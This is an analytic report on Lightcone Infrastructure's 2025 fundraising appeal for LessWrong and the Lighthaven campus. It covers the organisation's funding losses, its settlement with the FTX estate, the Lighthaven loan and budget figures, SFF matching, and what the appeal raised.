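# Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraiser for LessWrong and Lighthaven at the end of 2025

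## What Lightcone runs, how it lost its large funders, and the 2024 appeal

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led by Oliver Habryka. It runs LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence; the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for research on making AI systems act as people intend; and Lighthaven, a conference campus. On 13 December 2025, Habryka published an appeal on LessWrong asking readers to fund Lightcone's work in 2026. He wrote that it needed about $2M and that he expected to close it if it raised less than $1.4M.

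Three years earlier, Lightcone had relied on a few large funders. One went bankrupt and sued to get its money back, another withdrew, and the third temporarily halved its payments. Meanwhile, Lightcone had bought a hotel with borrowed money.

### The organisation and its projects

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, founded LessWrong in 2009, before Lightcone existed. He and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped maintaining it around 2012. By 2016 activity had fallen to about a quarter of its peak, according to Habryka's history in *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a page on the charitable funding site Manifund. Habryka rebuilt the forum software in 2017 and then recruited a team to run and develop it. By late 2024 the site was getting around 20 million page views a year from about 3 million users.

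The Alignment Forum, a section of LessWrong only for discussion of AI risk and the technical problems of alignment, followed in 2018. LessWrong's software also runs the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time.

Habryka considers Lightcone responsible for whatever is missing or broken in two overlapping communities, people who work on AI safety and the "rationality community" that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think more accurately. Its work therefore extends well beyond running websites. The team has investigated organisations that former staff accused of abuse, and it helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme that Jaan Tallinn largely pays for, build the software behind its grants. That software, the S-Process, combines the judgements of many independent evaluators,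 and by Habryka's count it had distributed over $100M in five years. The breadth of Lightcone's work matters for its funding because a foundation that likes a website may not want to pay for community building.

For most of its history, Lightcone was a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. CFAR was its fiscal sponsor, so Lightcone operated under CFAR's tax-exempt status. Habryka later moved Lightcone's work to a new, separate charity.

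### Buying Lighthaven

In interviews, LessWrong users increasingly told the team that they lacked collaborators and close feedback, which better website features could not supply. Lightcone opened a shared office in Berkeley in 2021 and then looked for something larger. In November 2022 it bought the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, for $16.5M, and then spent about $6M renovating it. The hotel became Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet with many nooks for conversations among two to six people. LessWrong's page on the campus gives 2023 as its starting date. Events there include MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers; Manifest, a conference about forecasting; and LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers.

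Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd, a private Singapore company, financed the purchase. The forum post *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd* cites Alameda County Recorder's records that connect the company with the sale through an "assignment of rents", which gives a lender a claim on a property's rental income. According to a complaint that FTX's bankruptcy estate later filed in court, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, an affiliate of Lightcone, completed the purchase on or about 4 November 2022. Slimrock lent it $20M for the purchase and renovation and took a deed of trust over the property, which works much like a mortgage. Habryka has confirmed that Slimrock belongs to Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, and that the loan covered the price plus $3.5M for repairs and renovation.

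So Lightcone's affiliate bought the campus, and Tallinn's company can claim it if the affiliate defaults. Habryka has also said that a Tallinn company owned all the equity in Lighthaven, though he added that the details were messy. His description is hard to reconcile with the complaint. He may have meant that Lightcone had little of its own to lose because the loan was larger than the purchase price.

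Interest is about $1M a year, or 5% of the original $20M, and is due each November. Tallinn provides much of the money for SFF, which has funded Lightcone, and a good part of Lightcone's spending goes to repaying its debt to his company.

When Habryka began the Lighthaven project, he expected donors to cover a shortfall of about $1M a year. Money for AI safety was plentiful then, and FTX was encouraging Lightcone to expand fast. Demand for Lighthaven was higher than he had forecast. The figures below come from *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka's post that opened the 2024 appeal.

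| Lighthaven | 2024, forecast | 2024, actual | 2025, forecast at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | $0.8M | $1.6M | $1.6M |
| Interest | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Revenue | $1.0M | $1.8M | $2.6M |
| Shortfall | $0.8M | $0.8M | none |

In 2024, the campus's revenue and upkeep were each $0.8M above forecast, so its shortfall was exactly what Habryka had predicted. The 2025 forecast depended on revenue growing by more than 40% while upkeep stayed flat. Habryka expected flat upkeep because 2024 had included one-off costs and a good deal of inefficiency.

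### FTX and the settlement

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, a week after the hotel purchase closed. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had been one of Lightcone's three biggest funders. Lightcone lost future grants and also risked having to return past ones, because bankruptcy law allows an estate to reclaim some of the money a company paid out before it failed.

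PacerMonitor's copy of the court docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), dates the suit to 13 May 2024. FTX Trading, its sister firm Alameda Research and three related companies sued CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC and the FTX Foundation in the Delaware bankruptcy court. They sought to recover "fraudulent transfers", a legal term that can cover a payment for which an insolvent company got no fair return, even if the recipient deceived nobody.

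The sum at stake was around $5M. According to the complaint, the FTX Foundation arranged two payments of $500,000 to a title company in July and August 2022, as a deposit on the Rose Garden Inn. The estate's lawyers called the deposit a loan and wrote that FTX's records showed no repayment. They also listed an October 2022 grant of $1.5M for general support, and alleged that Lightcone had put part of FTX's money into buying and renovating the hotel. Habryka denied that FTX's money had paid for the purchase, and in the 2024 appeal he wrote that FTX never gave Lightcone money directly for Lighthaven. The two sides settled before the end of November 2024 without resolving their disagreement about the deposit.

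Lightcone paid the estate $1.7M. Habryka said this was around half of what Lightcone had received from the Future Fund, and that another 15% went on legal fees. If those shares are right, Lightcone had received roughly $3.4M and spent about $0.5M on its defence. The case also took up most of Habryka's energy for a year.

Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, SFF's parent organisation, supplied the $1.7M as an advance on later donations. Whenever SFF's evaluators recommended a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn would pay out half and keep the rest, until he had kept $1.29M. The figure is below $1.7M because Tallinn, after the settlement negotiations, thought the lower amount fairer. At that rate, SFF's evaluators would have to recommend about $2.6M in grants before Lightcone received any grant in full. The same arrangement later halved the matching rate in the 2025 appeal.

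### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommends grants mainly to Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy supported Lightcone in September 2022 and recommended two more grants in 2023, worth $2.96M over two years. Of this, $2.59M was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant", a final payment from a departing funder, for the rest of Lightcone's work.

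Then Good Ventures stopped funding this area altogether. Habryka wrote in the 2024 appeal that Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendation to fund Lightcone, and that Open Philanthropy seemed to be avoiding whatever might damage Moskovitz's reputation. By his account, almost any involvement in building the rationality community ruled a project out, even if that was a small part of its work and there was a strong case for the rest. He found the exact boundaries unclear but was sure that Lightcone fell outside them, and a year later he wrote of "some kind of blacklist". He mainly argued that the decision had little to do with the quality of the work. As far as he knew, most of the Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI safety still thought LessWrong was well worth funding and the other projects were at least promising.

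Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of the Lightcone grants, gave a more guarded account in a comment on the appeal. Rose wrote that because Good Ventures left the area, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone or how much to give, and Rose was unsure what it would have decided. Rose did think well of LessWrong's record.

Habryka and Rose both attribute the end of the funding to Good Ventures' withdrawal. They disagree about what would have happened otherwise, and Rose's account seems more reliable. Rose had taken part in the grantmaking at issue, whereas Habryka was describing the opinions of people at another organisation while asking for donations. The exit grant also complicates Habryka's account, because in 2023 Open Philanthropy was already ending its support for part of Lightcone's work while continuing to fund LessWrong. Lightcone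 seems to have lost, because of politics and reputation, a funder that would probably have kept giving something to LessWrong. There is much less reason to think that it would have paid for Lighthaven and Lightcone's other work.

### What remained

That left SFF, but besides the halved payments, about half of its evaluators usually had to recuse themselves from Lightcone's application because they were friends of the team. Habryka believed this lowered the grants considerably.

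He estimated, "extremely roughly", how much of its 2022 funding Lightcone could still count on. Two thirds had been lost with FTX and Open Philanthropy, and half of the remaining third would go towards the settlement advance. That left about one sixth, before any allowance for the evaluators who stood aside. The estimate treats the three funders as equal in size, so it is only a rough guide.

The Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund both make grants in this area and might have helped, but Lightcone had never applied to either because of a conflict of interest. Habryka had been spending 10% to 20% of his time as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. He estimated that advertising on LessWrong would bring in around $40,000 a year, at about $2 per thousand views, while the site cost more than $1M to run.

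During 2023 Lightcone cut its annual spending from $8M to $3M, and a few rich individuals kept it going. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $1M each that year. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. A Manifund fundraiser with a goal of $1M brought in $82,005.

### The 2024 appeal

Habryka opened the appeal on LessWrong on 30 November 2024, when Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank. He asked for $3M to cover the following twelve months and expected to need about $2M a year after that.

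The difference was a postponed interest payment. Habryka explained in a footnote to the 2024 appeal that $1M had fallen due on the Lighthaven loan in early November 2024 and that Lightcone had negotiated a delay until March 2025. The next payment was due in November 2025, so Lightcone had two years' interest to pay within twelve months. In the 2025 appeal, Habryka wrote in one footnote that the payment was delayed from 2023 to 2024, but elsewhere that it was delayed from 2024 to 2025. The second version is almost certainly correct, since it matches his 2024 footnote.

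He said the first million would get Lightcone past the postponed payment and through to May. The second would carry it to November, when the next payment fell due, and the third would cover that payment and the rest of 2025.

On paper, the $3M was a net figure. Lighthaven's upkeep and two interest payments came to $3.6M, against $2.6M in expected revenue, which left $1M for donors to cover. The other $2M or so was for LessWrong, the other projects and general overhead. The largest part of that $2M was pay for the six core staff, at about $1.4M.

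Readers wanted to know whether their donations would be saving LessWrong or Lighthaven, and Habryka's answers in the comments are hard to reconcile. He told one reader, who doubted that LessWrong needed more features, that $2M of the $3M was mortgage payments. He told another that most of the cost came from LessWrong and the team's general work, and that LessWrong's costs endangered Lighthaven more than the reverse. Both answers are defensible, because they depend on which bills Lighthaven's revenue is assumed to pay. Donors are mostly paying for LessWrong and the staff if that revenue first covers the campus's upkeep and one year's interest, but they are mostly paying interest to Tallinn's company if it covers upkeep and then salaries.

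The second way of counting does show how little Lightcone could cut. Habryka wrote that missing the interest payments would have meant something close to bankruptcy, and that even laying off a third of the core staff, along with all the specialised software engineers, would have reduced spending by only about 20%. He also saw no real way for donors to fund only LessWrong or only Lighthaven.

The appeal started with $150,000 from a LessWrong user called Drethelin, after whom Lightcone named a garden on the campus. Smaller donors could get a T-shirt or a bench with a plaque for $1,000, but so many people wanted benches that Lightcone doubled their price within days. In the comments, readers reported gifts of $10 to $25,000.

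By the end of the fundraiser, Lightcone had raised just over $2M. Going by Habryka's milestones, this was enough to make the postponed payment and keep running until November 2025, but not enough to make the payment due that month.

Habryka's fallback was to borrow against a building next to Lighthaven that Lightcone owned outright and that was worth about $1M. Commercial lenders dislike lending to nonprofits, and the rates on offer were poor. In mid-2025, a grant from SFF and another from the EA Infrastructure Fund made the loan unnecessary. Lightcone had not applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund before that year. Habryka did not expect the fund to give again, because its leadership was about to change and he thought the new managers would worry more about being associated with Lightcone.

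## The 2025 appeal: budget, targets and matching money

With those two grants, Lightcone almost exactly broke even in 2025. It reported net spending of about $3.1M and nearly the same amount in donations and grants. The 2024 appeal had raised a little over $2M, so about $1M must have come from the mid-year grants and other gifts.

### The 2025 accounts

Habryka splits the accounts into Lighthaven and everything else, including LessWrong. Lighthaven earns back most of its costs from the groups that rent it, while the rest earns very little.

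Lighthaven cost about $3.6M in 2025, including the year's $1M interest on the loan from Tallinn's company, and earned about $3.2M. That left a gap of $0.4M. LessWrong and the other projects used another $1.7M. Lightcone also paid the $1M of interest it had postponed from 2024, which brings the total not covered by Lighthaven's earnings to $3.1M.

Habryka noted that this was almost what he had projected a year earlier. The individual items differed more from the budget in the 2024 appeal than the total did. "Upkeep" here means all of Lighthaven's costs except interest.

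| | 2025, forecast at the end of 2024 | 2025, actual |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven upkeep | $1.6M | $2.6M |
| Lighthaven interest for 2025 | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Lighthaven revenue | $2.6M | $3.2M |
| Lighthaven shortfall | none | $0.4M |
| LessWrong and other projects | about $2.0M | $1.7M |
| Interest postponed from 2024 | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Net spending | about $3.0M | $3.1M |

Lighthaven's revenue was almost 80% higher than in 2024, well above the forecast. But upkeep, which Habryka had expected to stay flat, rose by $1M. More events need more staff, cleaning and food. Lightcone may also have assigned to the campus some costs that the earlier budget counted as general work, which would explain part of the saving on the other projects. Without adjusting for any such change, $1.4M of extra revenue since 2024 reduced the campus's shortfall by only $0.4M, so each extra dollar from customers saved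 donors about 29 cents.

That roughly matches Lighthaven's pricing. In 2024, Lightcone asked many of the groups it already knew how much they would pay at most, estimated what hosting them would cost, and charged the midpoint. On average, organisers valued their events at about twice Lightcone's cost, so the midpoint was about one and a half times the cost. That left a third of the price for interest and other fixed bills. One reader of the 2024 appeal thought this too generous for an organisation that might go bankrupt, and suggested charging regular customers close to their maximum. Habryka expected to raise prices, because many organisers valued the venue more after their event than before it.

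*Our 2026 Fundraiser*, the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal, puts Lighthaven's share of the previous year's funding at about $500,000. Lightcone wrote that page before it had finished the appeal, so the $0.4M is probably the better number. Neither figure includes the postponed interest. With it, Lighthaven accounted for $1.4M of the $3.1M that donors and grantmakers covered, or about 45%. The donation page also describes most of the $2M that Lightcone wanted as money for LessWrong and related projects. That was a fair forecast for 2026, when Lightcone had no postponed payment to make, but would have been a generous description of 2025.

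One of the largest jobs of the year on LessWrong was rebuilding the site's software, which took about eight staff-months, or roughly $155,000 of work at the pay budgeted for the six core staff. Habryka said that the site became faster and that AI coding tools now handled its code better, but that the decision to rebuild was controversial among his staff. Moderation also took more time, because the amount of new content more than tripled and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text.

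### From $3.1M to $2M

Without the postponed $1M, the same operations would cost donors $2.1M in 2026. Habryka also expected Lighthaven to earn $100,000 to $200,000 more than in 2025, which would reduce the amount to between $1.9M and $2M if costs held steady. That amount includes the ordinary interest payment for 2026, which is part of Lighthaven's costs.

Lightcone Infrastructure would stay as it was if it raised $2M. It also described what would happen at one lower and one higher level of funding.

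If the appeal raised less than $1.4M, Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven. He promised to find a good home for what people had already written on LessWrong, but did not expect to be willing to run the site on a much smaller budget long term. He allowed that reasonably firm promises of later money could keep Lightcone open even if the cash fell short.

If Lightcone raised $1.4M, it would survive by borrowing against the building next to Lighthaven, the same fallback it had prepared for 2025. Habryka put the interest at around $70,000 a year. Arranging the loan would take a few weeks of staff time, and he thought the lender's restrictions on using the building would cost another $30,000 to $50,000 a year in lost income. Lightcone would therefore pay or lose $100,000 to $120,000 a year to fill a $600,000 gap. If it borrowed only $600,000, the interest rate would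 be nearly 12%. Lightcone would also start 2027 with more debt and with its one reserve asset already used as collateral.

With $2M, Lightcone would continue its work on LessWrong and Lighthaven, and its work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might overtake human abilities, and Lightcone had built the scenario's website. Habryka thought $2M would probably also pay for at least one more major project and one or two more staff. This looks optimistic, because existing operations would already use $1.9M or more and core staff cost about $230,000 each. Either the new staff would start late in the year, or grants outside the appeal would have to pay for them.

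### What the third million was for

Habryka was aiming for $3M. He named three kinds of project he would do with the extra million and said he would like to try out new people and pay more contractors, but he did not give a cost for any of these.

Habryka wanted to build tools for LessWrong that use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Lightcone had spent about two months on this in late 2024 and made a few useful things, including an autocomplete tool that Habryka still uses when he gets stuck on a long post. At the time, he concluded that anything really good would take a huge amount of work and be obsolete within a year. By December 2025, he thought the models had improved enough to try again.

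The second project was grantmaking infrastructure, based on a forecast about Anthropic, a leading AI company. Habryka gave a 35% chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026. If it did so at its valuation of about $300B, he thought its employees might be trying to give away over $5B a year by the end of 2026 and over $20B a year by the end of 2027, though he expected only about half of that to be spent. Lightcone had years of experience with the S-Process and had recently taken in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small grantmaker that members of the Long-Term Future Fund set up in 2024. Habryka wanted to expand the fund and build a system to help many donors find projects and agree on fair shares of the cost.

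Habryka saw a difficulty with this himself, since Lightcone is fairly hostile to the AI companies and so was not an obvious place for their employees to send all their money. When a reader asked whether a few rich Anthropic employees might soon cover the whole budget, he said he would not want more than about 40% of Lightcone's funding to come from AI companies or their current employees, with narrow exceptions. He argued that people in the same social group tend to think alike, and that Lightcone would feel pressure not to disagree with them. Another reader, a board member of Manifund, was less interested in this plan than in Lightcone's others and would have preferred the next project of this kind to go to Manifund, but admitted to a bias.

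Lightcone now runs Lightcone Commons, a platform where funders can rely on shared evaluators and split the cost of grants without committing money in advance. The first round of grants was settled by November 2026. In *Giving Tuesday*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made the platform central to his advice to donors that December.

Lightcone's remaining plan was to communicate more with the public about the dangers of AI. It was already going to work on a sequel to *AI 2027*. With more money, it might also produce videos and build more websites like that one.

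Lightcone would have kept part of the third million as a reserve. When the appeal opened, it had less than a month of cash. Lighthaven's upkeep and the other projects together cost at least $4.3M in 2025, or about $360,000 a month, so the balance was probably below $360,000. Raising exactly $2M would have left Lightcone in the same position a year later, and Habryka did not want it to "immediately drop dead in exactly 12 months".

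A reader who expected to be richer in a year asked whether to wait to donate. Habryka estimated Lightcone's discount rate at around 15% a year, perhaps 20%, so $1,000 at the time was worth about as much to Lightcone as $1,150 to $1,200 a year later. That rate is low for an organisation with weeks of cash left, and it only makes sense if he thought the appeal was likely to succeed. If one more gift might have decided whether Lightcone survived, money a year later would have been worth far less.

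### The matching money

SFF offered to add 12.5 cents for every dollar donated, up to $2.6M of donations. Lightcone had applied for 25 cents, but Tallinn's deduction for the settlement advance halved both the match and SFF's grants.

A gift of $1,000 brought in another $125 in matching money. Donations of $2.6M would have brought in $325,000, for a total of $2.925M, nearly the $3M target.

The half that Tallinn kept still benefited Lightcone, because it counted towards the $1.29M he was recovering. On $2.6M of donations, it would also have come to $325,000. Habryka wrote that meeting the target would bring Lightcone very close to receiving SFF's grants in full again, which implies that Tallinn had already recovered most of the $1.29M. In effect, SFF was still matching donations at 25%, with half of the match paying off an old obligation. The value of that half to Lightcone depended on SFF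 continuing to recommend large grants to it.

Lightcone counted the match in the appeal's progress bar. If the match also counts towards the three funding levels, donors themselves had to give the following amounts to reach each one.

| Total raised | From donors | From SFF | What Habryka expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4M | $1,244,000 | $156,000 | Survival, with a loan |
| $2.0M | $1,778,000 | $222,000 | Business as usual |
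| $3.0M | $2,675,000 | $325,000 | New projects and a reserve |

The progress bar also annoyed some readers because its first two marks were at $1M and $2M, and nothing in particular happened at $1M. One reader found this strange when the appeal gave $1.4M as the amount below which Lightcone would close. Habryka replied that $1.4M was not a very natural milestone, because reaching it would still mean major cuts, and that a mark there would make people pay too much attention to it. He wanted some intermediate goal, and whole millions seemed to him the best place for one.

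Two readers then said they had misread the bar or the post. One had seen the $1.4M figure but still thought the $1M mark was the amount Lightcone needed to survive. This reader urged Habryka to move the mark, arguing that it made it harder to raise $1.4M even if it helped the fundraiser reach $2M.

The complaint seems right, because if donors relaxed at $1M, Lightcone would still be $400,000 short of what it needed to stay open. Habryka's worry about a mark at $1.4M is also hard to reconcile with his own post, which gave that number near the top and again at the end. His reply did mention major cuts, which the post had left out when it described survival at $1.4M as a matter of taking out a loan.

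### What could change the budget

The largest uncertainty was Lighthaven's income. The MATS training programme had paid about $1.2M in 2025 for a total of five months, well over a third of the campus's revenue, but it was moving its summer programme to its own space. Habryka had expected revenue to rise more in 2026 until he learned of this.

He thought Lighthaven would eventually earn more without MATS, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other customer. The totals support this, since MATS paid about $240,000 a month and the campus earned about $285,000 a month over the rest of the year, assuming few other groups used it while MATS was there. But he doubted Lightcone could fill all the vacant time within 2026. If MATS took all its business elsewhere, Lightcone would need $1.3M to $1.4M of new bookings to meet his forecast.

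Failing to replace MATS would cost donors less than the full $1.2M, since an empty campus is cheaper to run. Habryka told one reader that for many weeks of 2026, a $100,000 booking for a large event would be worth as much as a $70,000 donation, and a $40,000 booking for a small one about as much as a $15,000 donation. At the rate for large events, losing $1.2M of bookings would equal losing $840,000 of donations. At Lighthaven's rate between 2024 and 2025, 29 cents per dollar, the loss would equal about $350,000 of donations. The $840,000 figure is an extreme case, but it would be enough to bring a $2M result below the shutdown threshold.

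Lighthaven's costs included around $300,000 in property tax, and Lightcone had applied for an exemption a little over a year before the appeal. Such applications take two to three years. If this one succeeded, Lightcone would get back whatever property tax it had paid while waiting, and the campus's shortfall for 2025 would shrink to about $100,000. But the decision might not come until late 2027, so Lightcone could not count on the money for 2026.

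Lightcone's own events made little difference to its budget. LessOnline drew over 600 people in 2025 and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. The year before, it had barely broken even and had taken about twice as much of the core team's time. Inkhaven, a new residency in November at which 41 writers each had to publish a blog post every day, lost about $50,000. Residents paid $2,000 to $4,000 each and sponsors gave about $75,000. Most of the loss was rent that Lightcone could have earned from other customers that month. About half of the residents received financial help. One resident who had paid in full thought this was too lenient. An organiser replied that everyone had paid something, and that among borderline applicants the team had favoured those who could pay most of the price.

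Lightcone also did some work for less than it could have charged. The AI Futures Project paid it around $100,000 for *AI 2027*, less than the staff time cost. Lightcone is the fiscal sponsor for several small projects and mostly charges them nothing. Those projects received about $1M in donations in 2025, so the usual fee of 6% to 12% would have earned Lightcone $60,000 to $120,000. Habryka was willing to take on more paid design work, but for a project with no other benefit he would want two to four times his staff's hourly pay.

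Lightcone pays its staff about 70% of what Habryka is confident they could earn in industry, and the actual share had been falling because he had not raised pay for some time. He wrote that core staff salaries were most of Lightcone's expenses. That is hard to reconcile with the $3.6M that Lighthaven cost, but it fits the $1.7M for everything else, since the 2025 budget included $1.4M for core staff. A reader of the 2024 appeal had suggested halving their pay. This would save about $0.7M a year, more than the difference between the amounts needed for survival and for business as usual, but it would leave staff on about 35% of what they could earn elsewhere when Habryka was hoping to hire.

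## What the 2025 appeal raised

The 2025 appeal raised enough to keep Lightcone open, but probably somewhat less than the $2M it needed for business as usual. The best public record is Lightcone's donation page on every.org, a fundraising site for charities, where Habryka asked most American donors to give. Lightcone had raised $1,457,155 there by 7 June 2026. By 25 August the total had risen by only $1,200, to $1,458,355 from 69 supporters, so the June figure is close to final.

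SFF's match should have added about $182,000, for a total of $1.64M, assuming nearly all of these donors gave by 31 March 2026, when the matching offer ended. Even without the match, the every.org donations exceeded the $1.4M shutdown threshold.

### Money from other sources

Lightcone also collected donations through Manifund. In January 2026, its page there showed $237,365 raised towards a goal of $1M, but donors had given some of that years earlier. An earlier copy of the page showed $82,005. The 2025 appeal could therefore have raised at most the difference, $155,360, on Manifund by January, and that amount includes any donations made there during the 2024 appeal. Adding all of it, with the match, would bring the total to $1.81M.

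Some gifts went through neither page. Habryka invited people with a lot of cryptocurrency to arrange a transfer with him directly, because every.org keeps 1% of cryptocurrency donations. He made the same offer to anyone with unusual assets. In the previous round, donors had given shares in private companies, which Lightcone still had to sell. One reader donated through a payment link left over from the 2024 appeal, and Habryka asked where they had found it.

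The progress bar on LessWrong was a broader count. It included the match and at least some gifts of shares, since one donor reported that the number went up after their stock transfer cleared. It would also have included the every.org donations, so adding the two figures would count most of the money twice.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) grants to Lightcone were separate from the appeal, except for the match. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1,311,000 for Lightcone, its fifth-largest recommendation, including a $500,000 matching pledge and a $150,000 early grant. At 25 cents per dollar, the pledge alone would match only $2M of donations. Together with the early grant, it would match exactly $2.6M, the limit Habryka gave, so SFF probably turned the early grant into matching money too.

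That leaves $661,000 with no matching condition, and Tallinn would have paid out half of that, about $330,000. SFF did not publish payment dates, and some of this may be the money that helped Lightcone through the middle of 2025. If all of it arrived after the appeal opened, Lightcone would have had at least $1.97M for 2026, almost exactly what it needed.

SFF also recommended $1,197,000 for four projects that Lightcone fiscally sponsors, including AI Lab Watch and John Wentworth's research. This money passes through Lightcone but does not pay for LessWrong or Lighthaven.

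Excluding grants, the two donation pages and the match total between $1.64M and $1.81M. To reach $2M, donors would have needed to give at least another $165,000 by other routes, which one or two large gifts of cryptocurrency or shares could have supplied. Reaching $3M would have taken more than $1M of such gifts, which is much less likely.

The 2024 appeal probably raised a little more, at just over $2M. But Lightcone needed $3M that year because of the postponed interest payment, so the 2025 appeal came closer to covering Lightcone's costs.

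### Who gave

One reader thought the title of Habryka's *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (2025) seemed aimed at people who had got rich from cryptocurrency, and wondered whether Lightcone wanted donations of around $20. Habryka replied that the title was mostly a joke, a play on the song "Toss a Coin to Your Witcher", but that there was some truth to the reader's impression. About 600 people had given in the previous round, and they still had to give an average of about $3,000 each to fill a $2M budget. If all 600 had given $20, Lightcone would have raised $12,000.

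Donations to the 2024 appeal were less evenly spread than even that average suggests. Three gifts mentioned in readers' comments, of $150,000, $100,000 and about $50,000, made up around 15% of the total.

The 2025 appeal seems to have depended even more on large gifts. Every.org lists 69 supporters, who gave about $21,000 each on average if that count is complete. The site may not count everyone, and small donors may have given in other ways, so the count is weak evidence that fewer people gave than in 2024. Still, an appeal that relied on small donors would be unlikely to produce such a high average.

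Donors who named a sum in the comments on LessWrong gave between $200 and $100,000. The largest gift came from a married couple who had given about half as much the year before. They said they gave more because less of their wealth was tied up in private equity, not because they were twice as impressed with Lightcone. One of them had also worked on the Inkhaven residency without pay, which they valued at about $10,000. The couple's increase offset half of the $100,000 that Lightcone lost when another large 2024 donor decided not to give again.

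The next largest gift was $25,000. Several people gave between $1,000 and $6,000, and one Inkhaven resident gave $400. The gifts that donors reported in the comments add up to roughly $150,000, two thirds of it from the couple. This is about a tenth of the every.org total.

Donors often gave personal reasons. A full-time AI safety researcher wrote that they would have made far less progress without LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and was giving Lightcone everything they had set aside that year for reducing existential risk. Another donor gave about $5,000, or two weeks' pay, because they thought the community was "on to something". They had considered explaining the gift as repayment for ideas that had made them more productive, but admitted that they had spent so much time on events in Berkeley that they were behind on everything else.

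Habryka did not press people who could not easily afford to give. One researcher had met a co-author at Lighthaven and felt that giving less than $1,000 would be free-riding, but had taken a pay cut to work at a nonprofit and had a large medical bill. Habryka suggested a symbolic amount and told them to build up savings first. He expected people to come under intense financial pressure to work on speeding up AI, and thought savings would help them resist it.

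Donors of more than $1,000 could get a T-shirt and a place on a public leaderboard, and donors of more than $2,000 could get a plaque at Lighthaven. For more than $20,000, Lightcone would name a meeting room, a gazebo or something similar after the donor. One person who gave about $5,000 joked about recruiting friends to reach the gazebo tier.

Donors outside the United States had more trouble, because gifts to an American charity usually earn them no tax relief. Habryka first recommended that British donors use NPT Transatlantic, which charges a flat £2,000 on any gift below £102,000. A reader replied that this made no sense for most people and suggested the Anglo-American Charity, which charges up to 4%. Another reader had just given £5,000 through it, for a fee of about £200 instead of £2,000. An arrangement with the German organisation Effektiv Spenden had ended. As far as Habryka remembered,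 this was because too few people used it.

Some readers swapped donations instead. An Australian wanted to give Lightcone $1,500, and an American wanted to give the same amount to global health charities chosen by the evaluator GiveWell. Each donated to the other's choice, so both could claim a tax deduction at home. A donor using a German platform made a similar swap for $3,000.

The appeal also reached people beyond LessWrong. Scott Alexander listed it first among the notices in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* in December 2025, and told readers that donating to Lightcone was a rare chance to support both an effective altruist charity and their local community. Alexander was hardly neutral, since he had given Lightcone $100,000 in 2023 and worked on *AI 2027*. Lightcone also lets the blog's readers hold their Berkeley meetups at Lighthaven.

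### A competing appeal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, was raising money in the same weeks from many of the same people. SFF let each organisation choose a matching rate between 25 cents and $4 per dollar donated. MIRI had chosen $1, while Lightcone had applied for the lowest rate, which Tallinn's deduction then halved. A $1,000 gift was therefore worth $2,000 to MIRI and $1,125 to Lightcone, as long as the matching money lasted.

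About 350 people gave to MIRI, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). More than half were new donors, but returning donors gave 62% of the money. MIRI received $582,427 on 31 December, the last day of its matching offer. It missed its $6M target, but in January 2026 one donor offered $2.9M to make up the difference. Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10M.

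Moskovitz's gift to MIRI is surprising if Habryka was right that Good Ventures avoided almost anyone involved in building the rationality community. Few organisations did more to build it than MIRI. Moskovitz may have been willing to fund MIRI's current work on AI policy and public communication despite its history. If so, the objection to Lightcone may be narrower than Habryka thought, perhaps to its running the forum and venue where controversial people gather. Alternatively, Moskovitz may have changed his mind.

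### Lightcone's finances in 2026

The appeal probably raised less than $2M. Lightcone and Lighthaven kept running, and Lightcone still built Lightcone Commons, the kind of project Habryka had meant to fund with the third million.

A LessWrong post from June 2026 estimated that Lighthaven made an operating profit of about $850,000 in 2025, before interest. That would leave the campus about $150,000 short of its $1M interest payment, while Habryka's accounts had put the shortfall at $0.4M. The difference between the two shortfalls is close to Lighthaven's property tax, so the estimate may leave out tax that Lightcone hoped to get back.

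Lightcone predicted that Lighthaven's revenue would rise from $3.25M to $3.5M in 2026, which would cover the interest in full. The campus would have to keep $150,000 of the extra $250,000, or 60 cents per dollar. Between 2024 and 2025, it kept only about 29 cents of each extra dollar. The higher rate is plausible if the new bookings are large events that fill empty weeks, for which Habryka estimated a rate of about 70 cents. But in June, bookings for the autumn were still sparse.

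Lightcone fell short of the $2.6M matching limit, which also delayed the end of Tallinn's deductions. Based on the every.org donations, Tallinn would have kept about $182,000 towards the settlement advance, compared with $325,000 if Lightcone had used the whole match. To recover the other $143,000 from ordinary grants, Tallinn would have to keep half of another $286,000 recommended by SFF for Lightcone.

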